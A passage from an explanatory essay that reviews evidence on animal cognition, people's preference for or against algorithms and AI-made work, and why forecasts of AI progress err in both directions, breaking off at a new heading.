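Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, tried the method on random data, which should give a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. The random data gave one 34.5 per cent of the time, and 84.3 per cent when they kept the gaps in the original records. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times. In 26 per cent of the shuffles, the shuffled labels separated the calls at least as well as the true labels.

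This removes most of the statistical support for the bonobo claim, but it does not show that bonobos can't combine calls. The shuffling test covered all the call types together, including the seven single ones, so it also failed to show that different single calls are used in different situations. Bonobos' calls surely carry some information about the situation, and the test may be too weak to detect it, with only 5 to 18 observations of each call pair.

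*Utterance evolution* takes a more favourable view of the wider evidence, describing several ways in which both chimpanzees and bonobos change meaning by combining calls. Wartel and colleagues accept that some other studies avoid some of these statistical problems. The claim that only humans combine signals is therefore in doubt, but nobody has found a wild ape that builds anything like a sentence.

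### Clever Hans and Nim

Researchers have also credited animals with abilities they didn't have. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed the ability was real, and a commission of experts found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers, and with questioners Hans couldn't see. The horse usually failed. He had been watching for a tiny head movement that people made unknowingly when he reached the right number.

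In the 1970s, psychologists at Columbia University raised a chimpanzee named Nim with sign language. His case is more instructive because their first analysis was careful and still misled them. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, collected more than 19,000 of his sign combinations. He had a vocabulary of 125 signs and seemed to follow rules of order. For example, he put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it only 124 times. The researchers checked whether a preference for certain signs in first or second place explained the pattern, and found that it did not.

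Then they examined three and a half hours of videotape and found that Nim's teachers had usually prompted him. The table compares his signing with that of children at an early stage of language.

| Type of utterance | Nim | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an adult's without a clear pause | 87% | 69% |
| Repeats all or part of the adult's, adding nothing | 39% of those that follow an adult's | 18% |
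| Repeats part of the adult's and adds something new | 7% | 21% |
| Overlaps with the adult's | 71% | Almost none, in the few available studies |

Neither the teachers nor visiting experts in sign language had noticed this. Nim's vocabulary almost tripled over the last 19 months of the project, but his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs, whereas children's utterances get longer. His longest utterance, a repeated request for an orange, had 16 signs but only five different ones.

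Terrace and colleagues also studied films of Washoe, another signing chimpanzee. Each of her 35 sign combinations followed a teacher's prompt or a similar utterance. Washoe was famous for signing "water" and "bird" near a swan, but she may just have named the water and then the bird.

Nim was not an ideal subject, since he had 60 temporary teachers and few of the people around him signed fluently. Still, films of other apes show the same dependence on teachers. Terrace later went further, writing in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* that chimpanzees "can't even learn words", because they sign to get rewards and never just to name something. The 1979 paper had accepted that apes could learn vocabularies of symbols, so his later claim rests partly on a stricter definition of a word.

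### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against mistakes like the one people later made about Hans. The rule, known as Morgan's canon, is not to explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan had watched his own dog learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog hit on the movement by accident and gradually improved it, so it did not need to understand latches, though it looked as if it did. Morgan later added that the rule allows a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the species has the higher faculty.

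The primatologist Frans de Waal thought scientists had become so afraid of treating animals as human that they refused to recognise human-like traits that animals do have, a mistake he called "anthropodenial". If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, he argued, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible, because otherwise the same behaviour must have evolved twice from different causes.

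Both rules appeal to simplicity, but Morgan measures it by counting mental faculties and de Waal by counting evolutionary changes. De Waal's argument is strong for chimpanzees but weak for jays, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago. Either rule matters less once an experiment can distinguish between the explanations, as Pfungst's did by testing questioners who didn't know the answer.

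### Reasoning about relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) make the most ambitious recent case for a sharp difference between humans and other animals. They argue that many animals learn relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

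Animals appear to do something similar in matching tests. An animal shown the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, because AA and BB each consist of identical items. Several species have passed, but Penn and colleagues think the animals may only be judging how varied each display looks. Entropy, one measure of variety, is zero when all the items are the same, one bit for two different items and four bits for 16. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find it harder to tell two different items from two identical ones than to tell 16 different items from 16 identical ones.

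In a 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned the test with 16 icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same", but fell to chance on "different", as the entropy explanation predicts. Two baboons can't represent all animals, though, and Penn and colleagues acknowledge that three orangutans and a gorilla passed with pairs. They reply that such tests can't prove that an animal understands relations. That criticism is fair, but it also makes failing the tests poor evidence that an animal lacks this understanding.

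Critics objected to different parts of the argument. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might reason better about relations if researchers could identify the early experiences that children need and give animals the same ones. Suddendorf (2008) thought it premature to reduce the difference to one trait, and attributed the apparent gap to the extinction of all our close relatives, such as Neanderthals and earlier human species. If they were still alive, the steps between apes and people might look much smaller.

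Penn and colleagues claim only that there is a large gap between the species alive today, and Suddendorf's explanation is compatible with that. They write in a note that all differences in biology are "ultimately a matter of degree". In their response to the critics, they placed their view closer to Darwin's than to that of many of their contemporaries. The remaining dispute is mostly about how large the difference is and whether one ability explains it.

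### Which claims failed

Claims that only humans show a particular behaviour have often failed. Toolmaking is the clearest case, and the research on jays refuted the behavioural part of the claim about memory. Researchers still dispute the evidence on false beliefs and combined calls. De Waal listed other traits once thought unique to humans that had turned out not to be, including recognising oneself in a mirror, but Business Insider's *Chimpanzees are forcing us to redefine what it means to be human* reports that he made a possible exception for language as rich as ours.

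Some claims that only humans show a particular behaviour have held up. No other animal is known to have discovered how to make fire, although the bonobo Kanzi has lit fires with matches that people gave him. Darwin imagined an ape admitting that it could not solve a mathematical problem, and that is still true if it means writing proofs. Claims that hold up attract little attention, so the famous cases make the failure rate look higher than it is.

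Claims that humans differ from animals in the degree or combination of their abilities have held up better. No known animal makes tools with as many parts as people do, or has progressed from its first signs to increasingly long sentences as children do. These claims have held up partly because they are harder to refute. One chimpanzee with a straw was enough to disprove Lane Fox's claim, but no single observation can show that apes use tools as much as people do.

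Claims that animals lack a particular behaviour also depend on how closely people have watched them. Lane Fox took the lack of reports as evidence that animals made no tools, but in 1875 almost nobody had spent long watching wild chimpanzees.

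## Do people overrate human abilities when they compare them with machines?

Lane Fox's mistake about animals and tools may have come from a lack of evidence rather than a bias towards humans. Psychologists can test for such a bias more directly by giving people the same advice or piece of work and changing only its stated source. These experiments give good evidence that people often prefer human judges and makers, especially in personal and creative matters. The evidence that people generally underrate what machines can do is weaker, and people sometimes trust machines too much.

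### Formulas and experts

The research began with a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the accuracy of two ways of predicting outcomes such as a student's grades or whether a prisoner will break parole. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the same kind of facts, using weights worked out from past cases.

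*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) summarises research comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas. Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that the formulas did better than the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were 10 per cent more accurate than people on average, and they did better far more often than they did worse.

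A 10 per cent lead is modest, and overall accuracy isn't all that matters. A doctor who misses a cancer usually does more harm than one who orders an unnecessary test, so a formula that makes fewer errors in total could still make worse ones. But the experts who heard about these findings in the 1950s overrated their own judgement. They usually didn't accept that a simple formula could match it, even though researchers had measured both.

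### Losing faith in an algorithm

For decades, the evidence that people distrust algorithms came mostly from anecdotes about such experts. Dietvorst and colleagues tested the claim in five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people read details from business students' applications and predicted each student's percentile rank in the class. Before starting, some saw how a statistical model had done on 15 students, some tried 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

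In all four experiments that tested the effect of seeing the model's results, people who had seen them were less likely to choose the model. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's, and the model had done better for 83 per cent of them. Even those people tended to choose the person. They lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but seeing a person's larger errors did not consistently reduce their confidence in the person.

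The participants' disappointment with the model was reasonable. In the first experiment, its predictions were off by about 22 percentile points on average, only slightly better than the error of about 25 points from guessing the 50th percentile for every student. But the participants were wrong to think they could do better than the model. Their own predictions were off by about 27 points, which is worse than guessing the 50th percentile every time.

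Seeing the model perform made participants less likely to choose it even when it was much more accurate than they were. In two of the experiments, they estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

### Taking an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then change their answer. Everyone doing a task got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's answers.

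The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is told 163 and changes the answer to 153, they have moved halfway and given the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

| Task | Participants | Weight given to "algorithm" | Weight given to "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
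| Predict how attractive one person will find another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mostly specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. The researchers expected participants to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's. They overestimated the public's dislike of algorithms.

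The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in Dietvorst's experiments people who had no information about past performance either preferred the model or were indifferent. Some of the apparent faith in human judgement is also faith in one's own judgement. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88 per cent of participants preferred the model's estimate to another participant's, but only 66 per cent preferred it to their own.

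Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. The professionals were less willing than the public to take advice, and largely ignored it whether it came from an algorithm or from people. As a result, they forecast less accurately than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

Even people who prefer an algorithm can give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants who received an algorithm's estimate learned that it combined the guesses of 314 people. They should have adopted it completely, but they moved their own estimates only 34 per cent of the way towards it. Participants who received one random person's guess should have moved halfway, but moved 24 per cent. People therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell further short of the weight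 it deserved.

### When people prefer a machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues, combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task for which people prefer AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples for which they prefer humans.

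The preference for humans is hard to interpret as a bias because it depends on how capable people think AI is. A patient who thinks a doctor is better than a program at diagnosis should prefer the doctor. That preference is a mistake only if the patient is wrong about which is better. The combined studies measured people's beliefs about AI's abilities, which may or may not have been true.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from consumer research and found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. This preference was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted worse to robots than to plain algorithms, while Lu and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger for robots. An average over such different studies is a poor guide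 to how people react to any particular machine, but both reviews are evidence against the idea that people simply dislike algorithms.

### Judging poems and pictures blind

People often rate machine-made work more highly when they don't know a machine made it. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a well-known poet, such as Chaucer, Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and five were imitations by ChatGPT. The researchers used the first imitations ChatGPT produced rather than picking the best. Participants identified the author correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they tended to take the imitations for human work.

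In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems. They rated the overall quality of the AI poems about one point higher than that of the human poems on a seven-point scale. But people who believed that AI had written the poems rated them 0.8 points lower than people who believed a human had, regardless of the real author.

These results don't show that ChatGPT writes better poetry than Eliot. In the first experiment, 90 per cent of participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and the AI poems were easier to understand and more likely to rhyme. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to the study in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

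Pictures give a similar result. In late 2024 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work, and 11,123 people took part. The typical participant got 60 per cent right, and the two pictures most often named as a favourite were both made by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers and found that participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap was similar whether the favourite was made by a person or by AI.

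Among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47 per cent still chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60 per cent of those with the most positive opinion. In every group, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI picture that they believed a human had made. The blog's readers aren't typical of the public, though, and the AI pictures were probably much better than average, because people who make AI art had submitted them.

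Chen and colleagues consider two main explanations for the link between liking a picture and thinking a person made it. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it, which would mean they expect machines to do worse. Porter and Machery suggest the second explanation for poetry. The 230 readers who weren't told anything about the authors provide some support for it. They rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, and each extra point they gave a poem went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance that they would call it human. But they might have formed a suspicion while reading, before they gave a rating, so the first explanation is still possible.

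*Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* also reports that people couldn't tell AI-made images from human-made ones and liked the AI-made images more. Yet they gave lower ratings to the images they believed were AI-made.

### What a label changes

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how labels affect a judgement of skill. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

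| Labels on the passages | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3. Haverals and Martin suggest the models learned the prejudice from human writing and from the human preferences used to train them.

Writing a passage to fit a style takes skill, so this is better evidence of underrating than a change in how much people enjoy something. But the human label named Queneau, and readers could reasonably assume he was good at his own exercises. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and got similar results, but only with the AI models. Some of the effect on people may therefore come from Queneau's reputation.

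*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on authorship labels, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read poems or stories by ChatGPT and gave them lower ratings if they believed AI had written them or helped to write them. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports an average reduction of 6.2 per cent, which the researchers could not reliably remove by changing the narrator's point of view, making the AI seem more human or presenting the work as a collaboration.

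A reduction of 6.2 per cent would take a rating of 5 down to about 4.7, so the label didn't make readers think the writing was bad. Ratings fell mainly because the writing seemed less authentic. A reader can value a poem about grief more if the poet has grieved, just as someone can pay more for a hand-knitted jumper without believing that machines knit badly. *Defending humankind* (2023) found a larger penalty for AI art among people who believe that only humans can be creative. The label may also affect what these people think the machine has achieved.

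### Which abilities people credit to machines

To show that people underrate machines, researchers have to ask people what a machine can do and then check their answers. The forecasting contests did this for future test scores, and most forecasters' predictions were too low. But experiments on art and advice mostly measure people's preferences.

A survey by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin comes closer. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were in 20 respects. Ten were abilities the researchers considered shared with AI, such as using logic and recognising faces, and ten were traits they considered distinctively human, such as having a personality and feeling love. Respondents rated humans as more capable in all 20. The shared abilities included doing computations, which a pocket calculator does better than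 any person. Unless respondents took "computations" to mean something much broader, they were plainly overrating humans, though the gap between their ratings of humans and AI on the shared abilities was small.

Santoro and Monin mainly wanted to know whether progress in AI changes people's idea of what makes us human. About 800 people read an article on either the "artificial intelligence revolution" or the remarkable features of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human traits. Further experiments produced the same result, including one in which people were merely told that AI was improving.

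This looks only partly like the AI effect. The researchers had expected readers of the AI article to play down logic and language as well, but the readers didn't. People can decide that love matters more without thinking less of a machine's logic. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. People who now use chatbots every day might react differently.

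### Trusting machines too much

People have also overestimated machines. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. In its best-known role, it imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He was alarmed at how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. The story doesn't prove that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

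How human a program seems is a poor guide to its abilities. PsyPost reports that in Jones and Bergen's 2025 Turing test, interrogators took ELIZA for the human slightly more often than they did GPT-4o, a far more capable program.

People can trust advice more simply because it is attributed to an "algorithm". Logg's participants knew almost nothing about the algorithm that estimated the man's weight, but its advice increased their confidence more than the same advice from people did. They were lucky that the advice was off by only a pound. In the experiment with national security professionals, one piece of advice gave a 12 per cent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. The United States did so on 29 December. Anyone who trusted that advice because an algorithm had supposedly produced it would have made a worse forecast.

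Fluent personal answers can have a similar effect. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. Other students had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and a language model playing invented students had written the rest. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students, apparently because the characters revealed more about themselves. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close, but still closer than at the start.

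Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that real people would create more closeness, so the psychologists underrated the machine. The participants made the opposite mistake, since the revelations that made them feel close came from students who didn't exist. The experiment can't show how a friendship would develop, because the partners' answers were fixed beforehand and didn't respond to what the participant wrote.

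*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) notes that many users of companion chatbots find comfort in the relationship. But a person can take comfort from a program without believing that it has feelings. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that people do see a more humanlike mind in machines that show social and emotional skills. This also led them to judge real employees as less human and treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the machine also had abilities that no human could have, which made the difference between machines and people obvious.

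## Why do the errors go both ways, and how should a forecaster allow for them?

People who underrate machines will probably expect progress to take longer than it does, and people impressed by a fluent chatbot may expect too much too soon. But most forecasting errors have other causes, some of which make forecasts too early and others too late. What someone is forecasting, and why, is a better guide to the direction of the error than Amara's law, which explains it by the length of the forecast and doesn't fit the record well.

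### Why forecasts come too early

People who plan a project tend to imagine it going well, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who planned in detail where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Planning in detail made the forecasts worse, probably because a plan lists steps but not interruptions. Building a nuclear reactor involves far more steps that the planner can get wrong than Christmas shopping does.

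Forecasters can also gain from giving an early date. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Patrick Winston, who told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was short the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A laboratory may lose its grant to one that promises more, and a company head who predicts an early date can attract investors long before anyone can check the prediction.

The same article warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple system work and assume that a practical one will soon follow. A practical system has to work almost every time. If a machine gets each step of a 50-step job right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish the job without a mistake only 61 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent, it needs to get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, which means cutting its error rate tenfold. A machine can therefore look nearly finished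 in a demonstration and still need years of work, as driverless cars did.

Late adoption is usually blamed on slow institutions. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls this explanation "cope for missing capabilities" in the case of AI. He argues that workers do a hundred things a day that need judgement and knowledge picked up on the job, and that no fixed set of skills can cover them. This is plausible for office work, but it can't explain delays where a regulator has to give permission. On either explanation, models score well on tests long before they are widely used. But if missing abilities are the obstacle, adoption could speed up suddenly once a model gains them.

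### Why forecasts come too late

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue such series by intuition and found that they badly underestimated the growth. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises the result in a formula. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). With perfect judgement, α and β would both equal 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

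For example, an index that reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years will reach 22,026 five years later. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a person would predict about 400. A person shown a graph would predict about 180.

How the numbers are presented makes a large difference to people's forecasts. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as the land available per person as a population grows, the typical student's β rose to between 0.5 and 0.7. In an epidemic experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*, the right answer was about a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 when people read that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and 256,000 when they read that cases doubled every three days. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that predictions were close to the truth when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand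 for equal multiples. Showing people more of the series doesn't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

This bias probably explains the public's errors about AI better than the specialists', because specialists can calculate growth and often use logarithmic charts. Many of them see exponential growth but expect it to end. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. They suggested that training models to reason had kept progress going after the gains from larger models faded, and that progress would level off without another breakthrough.

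Ge and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at twice its height at the turning point, which leaves room for only one more doubling after that point. Claude Opus 4.6 soon more than doubled METR's record, though the margin of error was wide. Ge and colleagues still thought exponential growth was plausible, and they offered the plateau as an alternative, not a firm forecast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) is therefore unfair to call their paper a case of "exponential blindness".

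Other forecasters expected growth to return to an older, slower trend. Suppose time horizons used to double every seven months and now double every four. Over 28 months, the old trend gives a 16-fold increase and the new one 128-fold. A forecaster who isn't sure which trend will hold might predict 5.5 doublings, halfway between the two, which is a 45-fold increase. If the new trend continues, the actual increase will be almost three times as large. Todd sensibly hedged this way in early 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate after he stopped at the end of the year.

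Forecasters may also assume a test that looks hard will take a long time to beat. Leading mathematicians described FrontierMath as their "best guesses for challenges that would stump AI", according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), but OpenAI's o3 soon raised the best score more than tenfold. Epoch AI suspects that this assumption also explains the low forecasts for the hacking test Cybench, since some respondents wrote about how hard it was instead of extending the trend in scores.

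Extending the trend would have helped only a little. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, used models' release dates to predict their ratings in a public contest between chatbots, then used those ratings to predict test scores. The table compares these forecasts with those from the AI Digest survey.

| Test | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result for 2025 |
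|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The survey respondents and the formula made almost the same errors on the first two tests, but the respondents did much better on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench forecast assumed agents that nobody had tuned for the test, and the researchers had warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

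### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. A common explanation is that evolution refined seeing and walking over many millions of years, so they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

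How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for machines, and relying on it causes errors in both directions. A robot that folds laundry seems close because the task is easy for people, while a machine that proves new theorems seems remote because few people can. But Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, doesn't give a reliable order either. Machines learned to recognise faces, which people do without effort, long before they could prove theorems fit for a leading journal.

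### From 2 per cent to 4 per cent

Test scores can't grow exponentially for long because they can't go above 100 per cent. A forecaster can allow for this by measuring progress in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. The odds, p/(1−p), are the number of successes for each failure.

Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent. The log-odds rise by 0.71, from ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 to ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18. For each further step of the same size, a forecaster who extrapolates in log-odds adds another 0.71, while one who extrapolates in percentage points adds two points.

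| Further steps | Forecast in percentage points | Forecast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% |
| 4 | 12% | 42% |
| 5 | 14% | 60% |
| 6 | 16% | 75% |
| 7 | 18% | 86% |
| 8 | 20% | 93% |

After six more steps, one forecaster expects 16 per cent and the other 75. The calculation also roughly supports Todd's rule that going from 2 to 4 per cent is as much progress as going from 10 to 20, a rise of 0.81.

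Higher up the scale, a straight line gives forecasts that are too early. A forecaster who sees the score rise from 42 to 60 per cent and extends the line will expect 96 per cent after two more steps and an impossible 114 after three. Extending the line in log-odds instead gives 86 and 93 per cent. On that scale, going from 90 to 99 per cent is a slightly bigger step than going from 50 to 90, which also helps explain why the last stretch of reliability takes so long.

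Using log-odds doesn't help if the pace of progress changes. On FrontierMath the best score rose from 24 to 40.7 per cent during 2025, a gain of 0.78 in log-odds. By September 2026 it had reached 94 per cent, a further gain of 3.13 in nine months. A forecaster who extended the 2025 pace would have predicted about 55 per cent for September using log-odds and 53 using percentage points. The two methods give similar forecasts in the middle of the scale, and here both would have been far too low because progress sped up.

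METR's time horizons use the same formula. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that METR assumes the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the length of a task doubles. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that this is roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Treating the two increases as equal overstates some of the early progress.

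### Two arguments from the record

People use past errors to argue for correcting new forecasts in opposite directions. The argument for discounting a forecast goes like this:

1. Since the 1950s, researchers and executives have promised human-level AI or finished AI products by dates that then passed.
2. This forecast is another promise of that kind.
3. It is therefore probably too early, and we should expect the event later.

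The argument for bringing a forecast forward has the same form:

1. Since 2021, most forecasters have expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did.
2. This forecast comes from similar people and methods.
3. It is therefore probably too late, and we should expect the event sooner.

AI forecasts have erred in both directions, but mostly about different things. The broken promises were mostly about general intelligence or working products, and often came from people with something to sell. The forecasts that proved too cautious mostly predicted scores, one to five years ahead, on tests that a computer can mark. A forecast that AI will replace a company's programmers by 2028 has features of both groups, so it is open to dispute whether it belongs with either.

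Each argument also has fewer independent cases behind it than it seems to. The optimists of the 1960s were a small group who knew one another and all believed that chess would reveal how minds work. The 18 failed predictions about driverless cars all concerned one technology. On the other side, forecasters have answered hundreds of questions about test scores, but a few advances in language models raised most of those scores together. If the next advance doesn't come, many forecasts could prove too early at once.

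Forecasters may already have corrected their errors, and correcting again would then make their forecasts worse. Most AI researchers had become wary of bold dates by the mid-1970s. Anyone who moved the cautious survey forecasts of 2022 even later, because Simon and Minsky had been too optimistic, would have increased the error. The people who answered the AI Digest survey at the start of 2025 were close on several benchmarks, so those forecasts needed little correction.

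Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether the recent, earlier dates for human-level AI reflect real evidence or the old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years ahead. That habit can't explain a forecast for next year, though excitement might. Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that expected dates moved much closer early that year, then further away than before. They moved closer again in 2026, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) asks whether this is another cycle of hype. Any fixed correction to the forecasts would have been wrong for at least part of that period.

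### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2005 about whether AI has a suitable reference class. They use a distinction that Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew in 1993 between the inside and outside views. Taking the inside view means studying the plan, the obstacles and the details of the case, while taking the outside view means ignoring these and looking at what happened in a reference class of similar cases. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did, so their past record would have given a much better forecast than their plans.

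In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote, "There is no outside view of when AI will arrive." He thought that no past event was similar enough, and that people pick analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson proposed collecting every prediction of an event supposedly unlike any other and counting how many of those events happened. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who invents a class of events after hearing the question already has a good idea of what it will show. Hanson replied that people's inside views are often so poor that a rough outside view usually does much better.

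Three years later, Hanson offered his own outside view in *Outside View of Singularity*. He counted perhaps four sudden increases in the growth rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred that another jump might be overdue, after which growth would have a doubling time of a week to a month. He also inferred that no single AI in a basement would take over the world.

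Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, in which Plato argues that life follows death as waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and stays out. In 2010 Yudkowsky called disputes over which comparison to use "reference class tennis". One blogger had classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new world, which supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would class it with the origin of life. He thinks past cases are a good guide only when the new case is as similar to them as one student essay is to the next. Hanson replied in the comments that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the real issue is how well grounded the chosen categories are.

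Yudkowsky is right that four events over 600 million years can't support a precise forecast. His objection is much weaker for test scores, where forecasters have many similar past questions, and simple trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Reasoning about causes can also fail, even when done carefully, as when a single bad input made the date from Cotra's model much too late.

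Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), complains that people now use "outside view" for almost anything, including trend extrapolation, trust in experts and a feeling that a claim sounds too strange. Someone who doubles a predicted timeline because "things generally take longer than people expect" is guessing the size of the correction, without the evidence that counting past cases would provide. A reader who reviewed the essay still found the broad distinction between inside and outside views useful, but agreed that people should say more exactly what they mean.

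### Adjusting two forecasts

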